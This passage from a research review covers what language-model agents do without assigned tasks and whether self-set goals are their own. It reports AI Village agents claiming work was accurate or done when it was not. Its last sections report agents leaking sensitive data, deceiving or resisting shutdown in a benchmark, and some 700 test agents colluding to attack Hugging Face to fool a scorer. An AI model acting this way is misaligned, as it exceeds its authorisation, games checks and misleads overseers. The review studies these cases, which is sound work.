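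*Mind the Gap* (2025) compares 1,718 tasks invented by people or by a GPT model. People more often proposed social activities and physical activities with everyday objects such as pillows and hangers, while the model more often proposed mental and artistic ones, such as music and writing. Raters found the model's tasks more fun and more novel, so a model's goals can differ from people's without seeming worse. The raters judged only the ideas, so their ratings can't show whether anyone would still enjoy the tasks after an hour.

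### Judging what is interesting

An agent that invents many goals also has to decide which are worth pursuing. In *A Matter of Interest*, 63 people and 12 language models rated contest mathematics problems from 0 to 100.

The models predicted people's average interest ratings well. Depending on the model, they accounted for 48% to 78% of the variation across problems. When the researchers split the people into two halves, the average ratings of each half accounted for about 72% of the variation in the other's.

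The researchers calculated how many points, on average, a model's ratings would have to move to match the distribution of people's ratings. The distance between two halves of the human group was 9.5 points. The best model, a small one from the French company Mistral, was 12.4 points from the human distribution, and OpenAI's o3 was 21.9. Pooling the ratings of o3 and three Mistral models reduced the distance to 9.1, about the same as between the two halves of the human group. This pool was the best of some 4,000 possible combinations, but pools that the researchers chose using some of the problems did about as well on others.

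Models also gave less varied reasons. In a separate survey, 48 contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad rated how important qualities such as a simple and elegant statement were in making a problem interesting. For each quality, their answers ranged from "not important" to "very important". When asked the same questions 50 times, most models used only one or two of the four possible answers.

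The researchers then had three of the models write 90 problems and removed the invalid ones by hand. A new group of people rated the rest about 60 out of 100 on average, whichever model had written them. But the models were much worse at predicting these ratings than at predicting ratings of human-written problems. The best model's ratings had a correlation of only 0.34 with people's, which could be due to chance. Models that had agreed with people about human-written problems were no better than the others at predicting ratings of the model-written ones.

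This result is the more relevant one for a system like OMNI-EPIC, where a language model filters tasks that a language model wrote. Such a filter's judgments could match people's on textbook problems and still be poor on tasks the model wrote itself.

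## What language-model agents do when given no task

In a task-free run, a language-model agent has tools and time but no assigned task. It also has no list of goals to choose from, unlike the people and models in the potion game, who had six. The agent in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* had similar freedom, but its software prompted it to propose a task before every run. Without such a prompt, some agents start elaborate projects and others reread the same files until time runs out.

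### Eighteen runs with a memory and an operator

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran six models three times each, for ten cycles per run. In each cycle, the agent could think, use a memory that lasted through the run, and send messages to a human operator, who replied but could not start a conversation. The agent could not run code or look anything up. At the end of each cycle, it wrote itself a note about what it had done and what it planned, and the software immediately started the next cycle.

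Szeider sorted the runs into three groups:

| What the agent did | Runs | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Built projects | 7 | GPT-5 (3), o3 (3), Grok 4 (1) |
| Ran experiments on itself | 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 (2), Gemini 2.5 Pro (1), Grok 4 (1) |
| Theorised about its own nature | 7 | Claude Opus 4.1 (3), Gemini 2.5 Pro (2), Claude Sonnet 4 (1), Grok 4 (1) |

One GPT-5 agent, for example, built a system for managing its own knowledge. An Opus agent began with the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle of whether a ship is still the same ship after someone replaces every plank, and applied it to its own identity. The groups overlap somewhat. Another Opus agent ran experiments on forgetting, but Szeider grouped it with the theorists.

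Szeider calls the behaviour of GPT-5, o3 and Opus 4.1 deterministic, but three runs per model are too few to show this. A model that built projects in only 37% of runs would still have a 5% chance of building them in all three. The settings also limited random variation in the models' text, so runs with the same prompt were likely to be similar. Even so, Grok's three runs fell into three different groups.

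The prompt also encouraged activity. It describes the agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and says it must "proactively choose what to explore", so an agent that did nothing would have been ignoring its instructions. The prompt also explains that the agent exists in cycles and has a persistent memory. The agent had no files, internet or code to explore, so its own situation was one of the few concrete subjects available. This may help explain why the agent turned to it in 11 of the 18 runs.

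The operator's replies also influenced some runs. An Opus agent linked its nature to a theorem in mathematical logic. When the operator questioned the connection, the agent moved on to scientific theories of consciousness. Later it asked about the "win condition" of their exchange, and the operator replied that the game was not infinite "since I'm mortal". The agent spent the end of its run on how being finite creates meaning. Szeider has since repeated the 18 runs with messaging disabled. No agent experimented on itself this time, and the runs that had previously included such experiments fell into the other two groups.

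### An ant-colony algorithm that never ran

One of o3's runs produced the most developed project. Its first stated goal was to build a "rich knowledge base through continuous exploration", a phrase that repeats the prompt. This goal has no test of success, because any new note would count towards it.

The agent then chose the behaviour of ant colonies as its subject. Ants have inspired algorithms for finding short routes, in which simulated ants leave "pheromone" on routes that work well. Later ants prefer routes with more pheromone, which gradually evaporates. Szeider doesn't describe the agent comparing this subject with others, so it is unclear how the agent chose it.

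While considering how such algorithms fail, the agent thought of using a negative pheromone to mark bad routes. Its design divides a route's attractiveness by 1 + τ^γ, where τ is the amount of negative pheromone and γ controls how strongly the pheromone counts. If γ is 1, three units of negative pheromone would make a route a quarter as attractive. The agent wrote pseudocode, analysed a small example with two routes, and proposed that negative pheromone could keep a learning agent away from hazards. It had no way to check whether someone had already published the idea.

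By the eighth cycle, the agent had a much more specific goal. It planned to compare agents with and without this protection in a simulated grid, and it specified what to measure, which gave it a usable way to judge success. It also wrote a Python script for the comparison.

The agent could not run the script. In the last cycle, it traced the program by reasoning alone and predicted that the protected agent would fail far less often. It also found four bugs, including a missing evaporation step and a possible division by zero. Reading code is a legitimate way to find such bugs, but the prediction only restated the hypothesis, and it concerned a program that the agent itself now considered faulty.

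The run therefore had no scoring step, and no learning step either, because the agent could not get a result showing that its idea was wrong. The agent proposed fixing the bugs as its next goal, but the run ended there.

### A prediction that turned out wrong

A Gemini agent set itself a smaller, testable goal. It first asked the operator what its purpose was, and learned that the experiment was about what emerges when an agent is free to investigate what interests it. The agent chose "emergence" as its topic. The operator approved its definition, supplied examples and mentioned the debate about emergence in AI. After several cycles, the agent asked whether it could anticipate its own behaviour.

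The agent's goal was to predict its first action in the next cycle. It predicted that it would message the operator about predictability in complex systems, but it started the cycle by reading the description of itself in its memory. The goal had a clear criterion, and the feedback showed that the prediction was wrong, so this run has the scoring step that o3's run lacks.

The experiment may measure whether the agent follows its own plans as much as it measures self-knowledge. The agent could see its earlier prediction when it acted, so it could have made the prediction come true by sending the message.

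The agent also judged its failed prediction leniently, counting it as partly right because its "meta-action was consistent" with its nature. For the next test, it predicted only whether its first action would use its memory or contact the operator, and chose memory. Gemini agents averaged 32 memory operations and 5.3 messages per run, so always guessing "memory" would be right about 86% of the time if first actions are typical. The agent's change of belief in response to evidence is a form of learning, but the run ended before it could show that its predictions had improved.

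### Thirty hours on an island

In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) put 13 copies of an agent called Eko on a simulated island with hills, 12 cubes, a rock and a ring. Each copy ran on Claude Opus 4.7 for 30 hours. It could move, jump, and pick up, place or throw objects, and it received the position of everything on the island as text. Every hour, the software reset the island and the agent's context, but the agent kept its notes and programs.

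The agents built towers, climbed hills, arranged cubes into pictures, and used the ring as a basketball hoop. They often decided what would count as success before an attempt. One agent surrounded a monument with eight cubes and tried to circle it by jumping from cube to cube without touching the ground. Another claimed a record of 50 juggling cycles, then checked the timing and found that it had been picking up the cube again before the cube flew. It cancelled the record and tried again under stricter rules, though no outside reward depended on the correction.

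To find out whether the 13 experienced agents had learned anything, Cloos and colleagues gave them four new goals, with an hour for each. The researchers compared these agents with 13 others that had the same model but empty memories.

| Test | After 30 hours | Empty memory |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that built more than two five-block towers | 8 of 13 | 2 of 13 |
| Average number of objects placed on the Spire | 10.3 | 3.5 |
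| Agents that failed to throw a block onto the Spire | 3 of 13 | More than half |
| Height of the tallest tower | Similar | Similar |

The island starts with enough cubes for two such towers, but throwing the rock hard enough creates more. When the researchers deleted every mention of this trick from one agent's notes, its average fell from six towers to two, but its other scores didn't change. Some agents also found that throwing during a jump sends a block much higher, which the designers had not known. When the researchers deleted this technique from another agent's notes, that agent took 19 minutes to land a block on the Spire instead of one.

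Notes could also do harm. One agent had recorded that it could not stack blocks reliably by placing them, and it built taller towers after the researchers removed this false note. Another agent attributed the ring's long flights to aerodynamics, although the simulation has no air.

This is close to the test described earlier for agents with frozen weights, but it has no comparison group practising goals set by someone else. The results are therefore good evidence that the agents learned, but not that choosing their own goals helped.

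### The loop, part by part

The table compares these runs with Absolute Zero and the humanoid robot with the joysticks, in the version guided by learning progress.

| Part | Humanoid robot | Absolute Zero | o3's ant-colony run | Gemini's prediction run | Agents on the island |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated goal | A path for one object | A programming task | Test an algorithm with negative pheromone | Predict its first action | Many, such as reaching the Spire |
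| Success criterion | Distance from the path | A fixed rule for correct answers | Planned but never applied | The action matches the prediction | Often set by the agent |
| Choice among alternatives | Favours objects with most progress | Learned from a reward for difficulty | Chose a subject, with no comparison described | Chose a topic after talking to the operator | Varies; one agent looked for shapes it had not made |
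| Attempt | Moves its arm | Writes an answer | Writes equations and code | Acts in the next cycle | Acts on the island |
| Feedback | Measured movement | Python's output | None from outside | The recorded action | Positions of objects |
| Learning | Stores movements and reaches more outcomes | Changes its weights and scores higher | Keeps notes, with no measured gain | Revises a belief, with no measured gain | Keeps notes that improve later scores |
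| Next goal | Another path | Another task | Fix the bugs | Predict the type of action | New goals for 30 hours |

Language-model agents have little trouble stating goals and finding the next one, which earlier robots needed special machinery to do. Whether the loop includes scoring and learning steps depends heavily on the environment. An agent can find out that it has failed when it acts on an island or runs code in a Python interpreter, but often can't when it has only a memory and an agreeable operator. The table also doesn't show differences in quality. The robot's score is always calculated the same way, whereas the agents on the island can change their criteria at any time, for better or worse.

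### Many agents do almost nothing

*Read and Ignore* (Kozachek and Srivastava, 2026), a much larger study, found far less activity. Kozachek and Srivastava placed ten models, most of them small or no longer current, in folders of public-service records. The folders covered a city's budgeting round, hospital staffing, a course catalogue and waterway monitoring. Each contained useful work to do, such as a pending review or a gap in the data. The agents could read and write files and run Python for up to 50 turns.

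In 1,800 runs, agents were told "Do what you want." or "You have no assigned task.", or were asked to explore and decide what to do. They read the records in 96.9% of these runs but wrote something or set themselves a task in only 18.7%. In 80.3%, they wrote no file and continued until they reached the limit, often rereading the same material. When explicitly asked for a summary, they produced something in 86.0% of runs, although they read the records in only half.

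The models differed widely. Gemma-3-12B never produced anything. Apertus-8B produced something in 90% of its runs, but in 52% of all its runs it produced only empty or generic files. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote files that were consistent with the records in 37% of its runs and files that contradicted them in 13%.

The experiment's design may explain some of the inactivity. In 32.4% of runs, the agent stated that it needed an instruction, but it had no way to ask a user for one. An employee who found an unfamiliar folder and the note "Do what you want" might also check before changing anything.

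### Free weeks in the AI Village

The AI Village is a long-running public experiment in which agents work together. According to AI Village's review of 2025, each agent has a computer, internet access, a Google workspace and a shared group chat. The organisers usually set a weekly goal but sometimes let the agents choose. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the summaries of these weeks given below, and the organisers warn that they may contain mistakes.

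For one week in October 2025 when the agents could choose their own goals, the organisers banned documents, spreadsheets and reports of supposed bugs, because the agents had been producing so many of them. AI Digest's *Choose your own goal!* (2025) describes Claude Sonnet 4.5 making six pieces of art with code. It spent about 40 turns on one error before finding that extra closing braces were the cause. The software provided the scoring step in this case, because the picture would not appear until the code was right.

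Two months later, two Gemini agents spent the start of another free week listing apparent faults in their computers. AI Digest's *Each agent* (2025) reports that an organiser then told them that most of these faults were their own mistakes. One agent concluded that its project rested on misinterpretations and dropped it. The agents had plenty of feedback from their computers but needed a person to correct their reading of it.

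In February 2026, the agents produced much more, including dashboards, an operations handbook and a series of 52 essays on working together. They also built a timeline of the Village's history, which grew from 276 to 487 events in two days. AI Digest's *Pick your own goal* (2026) notes that the agents reported that all the timeline's dates were accurate, but one of them then found 34 that were wrong. Another agent reported adding a section to the handbook, but the upload had silently failed. Other agents noticed that the section was missing, so a group can sometimes catch mistakes that the agent responsible fails to check for.

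Many of these projects were about the Village itself. The organiser's opening message may have encouraged this, because it described the retirement of the longest-serving agent and its 293 days there. Some agents then worked on an archive of the Village's history and on essays about retirement.

### How much comes from the set-up

The four set-ups encouraged activity in different ways:

| Study | Encouragement to act | When an agent stops | Typical result |
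|---|---|---|---|
| Szeider | Prompt tells it to explore | Another cycle begins | A project or inquiry in every run |
| Cloos and colleagues | Persona file calls it "naturally curious" and easily bored | A message asks it to continue | Varied activity, with some rest |
| Kozachek and Srivastava | Little or none | The run ends | Reading without writing |
| AI Village | Organisers ask for a goal and, in February, urge constant work | Organisers sometimes remind it to work | Many projects |

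The models differ as well, so the table can't isolate the effect of the encouragement. Claude Sonnet 4 appears in two of the studies, which allows a rough comparison. It pursued a project or inquiry in all three of Szeider's runs. In Kozachek and Srivastava's study, it wrote something or set itself a task in 32% of the runs with records and 11% of those in a nearly empty folder. The measures aren't equivalent, since an agent that thought about its own nature for 50 turns could have counted as producing nothing under the second measure.

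Cloos and colleagues influenced their agents' behavior as well as their mood. They used the notes file to instruct agents to mark unverified ideas as hypotheses and record what would refute them, which probably encouraged some of the experiments on the island. They also reset the agents every hour, because without resets the agents became less active after a few hours and often fell into idle loops.

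Other work from 2026 suggests that activity often depends on such support. *The Autonomous Agency Scale* (2026) assessed task agents and attributes all their idle activity to schedules, such as a nightly self-improvement cycle. Only a companion system, designed to be active between conversations, passed the paper's test of whether a system continues without a trigger. The overnight session in *GenericAgent* (2026) also began with an automatic message.

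Removing instructions that discourage autonomy may not be enough to keep agents active on their own. In *OpenLife* (2026), six agents spent long periods on the chat platform Discord, mostly reacting to people and to one another. The developers removed such instructions and later gave the agents a daily income. Activity increased but did not become self-sustaining.

Training on tasks could be part of the reason. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) measured the share of important objects, places and states that an agent discovered in 100 steps without a task. Training the small model Qwen3-4B to complete tasks reduced its average from 28.5% to 18.8%.

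### Does the agent want any of this?

Checking each part of the loop can show that an agent stated a goal, applied a test and did better later, but not that it wanted to reach the goal or enjoyed trying. Cloos and colleagues describe much of the activity on the island as autotelic in the older sense, meaning the agents appear to pursue it for its own sake. They base this on behaviour and leave open whether the agents experience anything. The agent that cancelled its juggling record applied a stricter standard with no reward for doing so, but a program can do that without caring about juggling.

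Agents' descriptions of themselves are weak evidence, especially when a file tells them they are curious. Szeider gave each model all 18 histories, presenting each history as the model's own, and asked it to rate the experience behind them from 1 (none) to 10 (a full human level). GPT-5 gave Claude Sonnet 4's histories an average of 3.7 and Grok gave them 9.3, although Grok rated its own histories at 1. The ratings seem to depend more on which model gives them than on what happened in the run.

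Models may talk about experience because their training data contains people talking about it. In the lecture slides *What Do LLMs Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2026) treats this as a competing explanation for such talk. The explanation doesn't prove that experience is absent.

### Experiments that would add the missing parts

Several changes to these studies would show more about which parts of the loop an agent can supply.

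1. Give Szeider's agents a Python interpreter and more cycles. Before each attempt, the agent would submit its criterion of success to a separate program, which would apply it without letting the agent change it. The ant-colony algorithm could then fail.
2. Repeat the self-prediction test at least 50 times and hide each prediction from the agent while it acts. Comparing its accuracy with always guessing the most common action would show whether it has any special knowledge of its own behaviour.
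3. Restart an agent many times from the same saved memory and have it list several candidate goals before choosing one. This would show how stable its choices are and whether it favours goals on which it has been improving.
4. Pair each agent on the island with another that receives the first agent's goals as assigned tasks, for the same length of time. If the agents that chose for themselves did better on new goals, choosing would have helped.
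5. Change only the encouragement. *TerraLingua* (2026) compared agents told that they were free to choose their own goals with agents that received no motivational instruction and agents encouraged to be creative. Cloos and colleagues included five agents without the persona file, and larger groups would allow a more precise comparison.
6. Let agents stop without an automatic message to continue, interrupt some of their projects, and record whether they return to them when other activities are available. This would measure how persistently an agent pursues a goal, though still not whether it enjoys doing so.

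## What self-set goals show about autonomous goal formation

Szeider's agents chose their own subjects, but a prompt had told them to explore. An agent can therefore state a goal that nobody gave it, even though people indirectly caused it to have that goal. An agent can get a goal in at least four ways, and the example of the robot arm and the ball on the table can illustrate all of them.

- Assigned goal: someone tells the arm to put the ball in the far left corner.
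- Subgoal: a cup is in the way, so the arm moves the cup. Nobody mentioned the cup, but the arm moves it only to get the ball into the corner.
- Chosen goal: nobody asks for anything. The arm picks the far left corner because its selection rule favours targets on which it is improving.
- Changed rule: the arm stops choosing targets by learning progress and starts choosing whichever ones keep the ball from falling on the floor, although nothing in its program told it to switch.

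An agent can choose a different goal without changing the rule it uses to choose. In the earlier example with three goals, the arm moved most of its practice back to the near edge when it began to forget that skill, but the formula that produced its choices stayed the same. We can write such a rule as g = f(h), where *f* turns the agent's history *h* into a choice of goal *g*. New experience changes *h*, which can change *g*, but the rule changes only if *f* is replaced.

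### Can these systems change their own rules?

Autotelic systems so far have shown that agents can choose goals. In CURIOUS and the humanoid with the joysticks, designers wrote the rule for choosing goals, and the agent's experience determined which goals it selected.

Absolute Zero also trains its proposer, which learns new ways to earn a reward for difficulty, but the model can't change what is rewarded.

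This requirement is arguably too strict, because any change to a rule comes from some earlier process, in people as well as machines. A fairer requirement is that the agent can revise the standard by which it judges its goals, in response to what happens when it pursues them. Absolute Zero has not done this, unlike a pianist who comes to play for reasons of her own.

Language-model agents with frozen weights are harder to classify because part of what guides them is text they can edit. OpenClaw reportedly added instructions to its own configuration file, and the agents on the simulated island could have written themselves new principles for choosing projects. Such edits don't show that an agent's standards have changed, because the same frozen model decides what to write, and an edit may serve a goal the agent already had.

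Nobody wrote these models a rule for selecting goals. Training gave them tendencies, such as GPT-5's habit of repeatedly making the same potion. The designers may not have intended such a tendency, but that alone doesn't make it the agent's own.

### Does a built-in drive make the goals the designer's?

One argument holds that an autotelic agent's goals are its designer's, even if the designer never thought of them. The designer builds the drive, and the drive and the environment together determine which goals the agent adopts. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (van Lier and Muñoz-Gil, 2024) makes a similar argument about a Mars rover, which does remarkable things by itself but does not decide whether to explore.

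In *DeepThought*, Oliveira, Figueiredo and colleagues (2023) similarly complain that language-model agents' goals either come from outside or result from random exploration. They propose giving a system a built-in "desire" to improve its understanding and control of the world. One of its modules would earn rewards for actions that improve its predictions. They have not tested this system. Its drive would also come from a designer, so if the arm's goals belong to its programmers, then by the same argument this system's goals belong to its designer.

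The usual reply is that people didn't choose their basic drives either. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, treat the rewards that move an animal, including those for play and exploration, as products of evolution. They define the best reward function for an agent as the one that gives it the highest expected fitness across a range of environments,

r* = argmax_r E[F(h)],

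where *h* is here the full history of an agent that learns with reward *r*, and *F* is the fitness of that history.

Singh and colleagues then searched for such rewards in a simulated world of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. An agent gained a point of fitness for every step on which it was not hungry. Drinking earned no points, but a thirsty agent could not eat. They tried 3,240 reward functions, each assigning a value to every combination of hunger and thirst, and let agents learn with each one for 75,000 steps.

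The best reward function gave −0.01 for being hungry and −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty, so it punished thirst directly. Every function that outperformed the best one based on fitness alone also punished thirst. But agents with too strong an aversion to thirst drank plenty and gained less fitness.

The search scored agents only on hunger, yet it produced agents with a separate drive to avoid thirst. A drive can therefore differ from the purpose of the process that built it. This weakens the argument that an agent's goals belong to whoever built its drives. Evolution built the drives that lead a child to make a sandcastle, but few people would call the sandcastle evolution's project.

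But the reply has two limits. Unlike evolution, a designer has intentions and may build a drive to get certain results, and can inspect it and replace it the next day. Also, no agent in the experiment changed its own rule. An agent learned where the water was during its lifetime, but only the search outside it could change what it found rewarding.

### Upkeep and new purposes

On a stricter view, none of this is enough for agency. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil note that philosophers often tie agency to biological self-regulation. An animal has to keep feeding and repairing itself or it will die, so things can go well or badly for it regardless of what anyone else thinks. On this view, an agent's norms have to come from this need to maintain itself.

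By that standard, getting the ball to the far left corner is not the arm's own goal, because missing lowers its score but doesn't affect how long the arm lasts. A robot that looks for its charger comes closer to having its own goal, although people still built its body and decided what counts as a low battery.

This requirement is hard to reconcile with the definition of an autotelic agent, which excluded the same robot because it was serving a bodily need. Anyone who holds the stricter view also has to explain human goals that have little to do with survival, such as solving a chess problem.

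Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil take a middle position that requires neither life nor consciousness. They accept that every autonomous system starts with goals from a designer, "whether this is a programmer or, metaphorically, mother nature". To be an agent, in their view, a system must develop new goals while pursuing the ones it was given. Its history, the range of things it can do, and its surroundings must all influence these new goals, and must themselves change in response to what the agent does. Their example is a capuchin monkey that learns from other monkeys to crack food open with a stone, and then starts trying to crack open anything it finds.

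The arm meets part of this standard. Its history affects which targets it chooses, so two arms with the same program can practise different ones. It also learns new swings. But the far left corner was in its goal space from the beginning, so choosing it is more like a monkey picking one nut from a pile than like the monkey's new interest in cracking things.

In 2024, van Lier and Muñoz-Gil judged that language-model systems were not yet agents. They found that Coscientist, a system that plans and runs chemistry experiments, had a fixed set of four tools and kept nothing from one experiment to the next. They were more positive about a simulated town whose characters, run by a language model, remember what happens to them and plan their days accordingly. When one character invited others to a Valentine's party, some changed their plans to attend.

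They conclude that these characters could count as genuine agents within the simulation. The party is weak evidence for this, since the researchers had told the host to organise it and the guests got the idea from the host. It shows that a goal can spread between characters and that a character's memories affect whether it accepts the goal, but nobody at the party invented a new kind of goal.

The corner could be the arm's own goal according to the evolutionary reply, but not according to the stricter view, and the middle position is that the arm falls short of agency. The dispute is mostly about what "own" should mean, and no measurement of the arm would settle it. It matters less for safety, because an agent can do harm whether or not the goal it pursues is its own.

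### Harmful choices without a harmful instruction

In *The Shadow Self*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents do harmful things when nobody asks them to. They distinguish misuse, in which someone supplies a malicious input or tampers with the agent, from malfunction, in which an unreliable agent makes a mistake. They reserve "misalignment" for a reliable agent that acts unethically in a harmless situation.

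Language models generated the situations. Each combined one of five motives, such as avoiding effort or resisting shutdown, with one of five types of risky action. It gave the agent a role, a problem, working tools and a fact that made the risky action tempting. It also had to include a safe way to deal with the problem. Of 2,500 candidates, 1,396 passed checks for realism, harmlessness and other qualities. An agent could use its tools up to ten times, and GPT-4o then judged what it had done.

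In one example, an agent summarises patient records for a hospital overwhelmed with emergencies. A doctor is waiting for the next summary, and the agent decides to send the records to an outside service because that would be faster.

Across 21 models, agents took the risky action in 20.9% of situations on average. Claude 4.5 had the lowest rate, at 10.7%, and a small Qwen model the highest, at 25.6%. The rates also depended on the situation:

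| Situations | Risky action taken |
|---|---|
| Built around avoiding effort | 26.0% |
| Built around resisting shutdown | 15.8% |
| With a chance to disclose sensitive data | 41.5% |
| With a chance to deceive someone | 37.0% |
| With a chance to blackmail someone | 0.3% |

These figures do not apply to ordinary use, because Chen and colleagues designed every situation to contain a temptation. People who checked 60 attempts agreed with GPT-4o about the risky action in 95% of them. That is good agreement, but the three disagreements could still move a rate by up to five percentage points.

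Chen and colleagues attribute the behaviour to the agent's internal preferences, values or "even latent objectives", but the results don't establish that the agents had objectives of their own. The motives in the table describe how the researchers built each situation, and an agent in a "resisting shutdown" situation may have acted for some other reason. The hospital agent seems to have chosen a bad subgoal. It was trying to produce summaries quickly, as people wanted, and chose a harmful way to do it.

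A closer look at 20 failures supports the same conclusion. In 16 of them, the agent recognised that several values were at stake but put something like efficiency or convenience ahead of safety. In two others, it misjudged what it had permission to do, and in the last two, it kept choosing risky tools that the task didn't require. Only those last two are hard to explain as a means to the assigned goal, and they could be mistakes.

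The models often seemed able to recognise the problem. When GPT-4.1 read a short description and had to choose between the safe and the risky action, it chose the risky one 13.5% of the time, compared with 20% when it acted in the full situation. It took the risky action 25.75% of the time when told that it was risk-tolerant, and 17% when told that it was risk-averse.

Safeguards helped little. An instruction to avoid legally or ethically questionable behaviour reduced GPT-4.1's rate of risky actions from 20% to 17%. It prevented the risky action in about 8% of all situations, but in another 5% the agent took a risky action it had not taken without the instruction. Chen and colleagues suspect that the instruction changed the agent's decisions in unintended ways, though some of these reversals could be ordinary variation between runs. A separate safety filter correctly flagged only one attempt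 in 400.

### Agents that exceeded their scope

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, though nobody had told them to. The fullest account of their reasoning is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research.

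About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible because of errors in the test. They had already worked out how to produce the right answers without doing the work, but expected an automatic scorer to check their methods and fail them. They were looking for information at Hugging Face that would help them fool the scorer.

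METR had AI agents read the reasoning of 100 participants and label their motives. An agent could have several.

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever was available | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
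| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators did not have time to check these labels closely, so the smaller differences mean little. But the overall pattern fits subgoals of an assigned task. The agents pursued a passing score by means nobody had authorised. They recognised that the attack was outside the scope of their task and joined anyway, so they did not simply misunderstand the limits. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, adds that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. Their efforts to hide what they had done were aimed at the scorer.

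Agents helping one another is harder to explain this way. Some agents took risks that could ruin their own chances, or ended their runs early, to get information for the others. One had a large budget left but believed that the scorer would reject its answer anyway. It reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." This explains why it thought it had little to lose, but not why it wanted to help the others, which its own task gave it no reason to do.

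Helping may have been a new goal in the sense that no person assigned it, but that wouldn't mean the agents had changed their own standards. Greenblatt mentions that, according to OpenAI, agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. If agents that shared information there earned higher scores, training could have reinforced a tendency to cooperate. The agents may also have treated their similar tasks as one shared problem. METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, so it doesn't show which explanation is right.

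### Observations that would tell the cases apart

An agent's explanation of its reasons is useful evidence, but the agent could give the same explanation for a subgoal, a chosen goal or a changed rule. Changing one thing and checking whether the agent still pursues the goal is more informative.

| Explanation | What to change | What the agent should then do |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned goal | Withdraw or replace the instruction | Stop, or follow the new instruction |
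| Subgoal | Keep the assignment but offer an easier way to complete it | Drop the subgoal |
| Chosen goal under a fixed rule | Give the agent different experiences | Choose other goals, as the rule predicts |
| Changed rule | Restore the earlier options and record of experience, but keep the suspected change | Choose differently from before, and keep doing so |

The situations in *The Shadow Self* always include a safe option, though not necessarily an equally fast one. For the hospital agent, the researchers could add an internal tool as fast as the outside service. If the agent switched to the internal tool, sending the records outside was a subgoal of speed. If it kept sending them out, its choice would need another explanation.

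Researchers could run a similar experiment based on the July incident, using a properly isolated copy of the test. According to METR, OpenAI's scorer did not check the agents' methods, so they could have earned full marks with the answers they already had. Researchers could tell this to one group of agents but not another. If the informed agents submitted their answers and stopped investigating the scorer, investigating it was a subgoal. Researchers could also guarantee some agents a pass and see whether they still helped the others.

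A changed rule is the hardest of the four to establish because an observer has to know the old rule. Anyone can read the arm's rule in its code, but researchers have to infer a language model's rule from its choices, as Molinaro and colleagues did with the potion game. A surprising choice may only mean that the researchers inferred the rule wrongly. To show that it changed, they would need to fit a rule to the model's choices before the suspected change, use it to predict later choices, and show that the predictions fail across many situations.

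They would also have to find out what caused the change. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators of such incidents to ask whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour. Researchers could check this by comparing saved versions of the model from before and after each run. If the new pattern appears only after a certain run, training changed the rule. If it appears while the weights are frozen, the cause must be in the agent's context, notes or tools, and researchers could remove these one at a time to find it.
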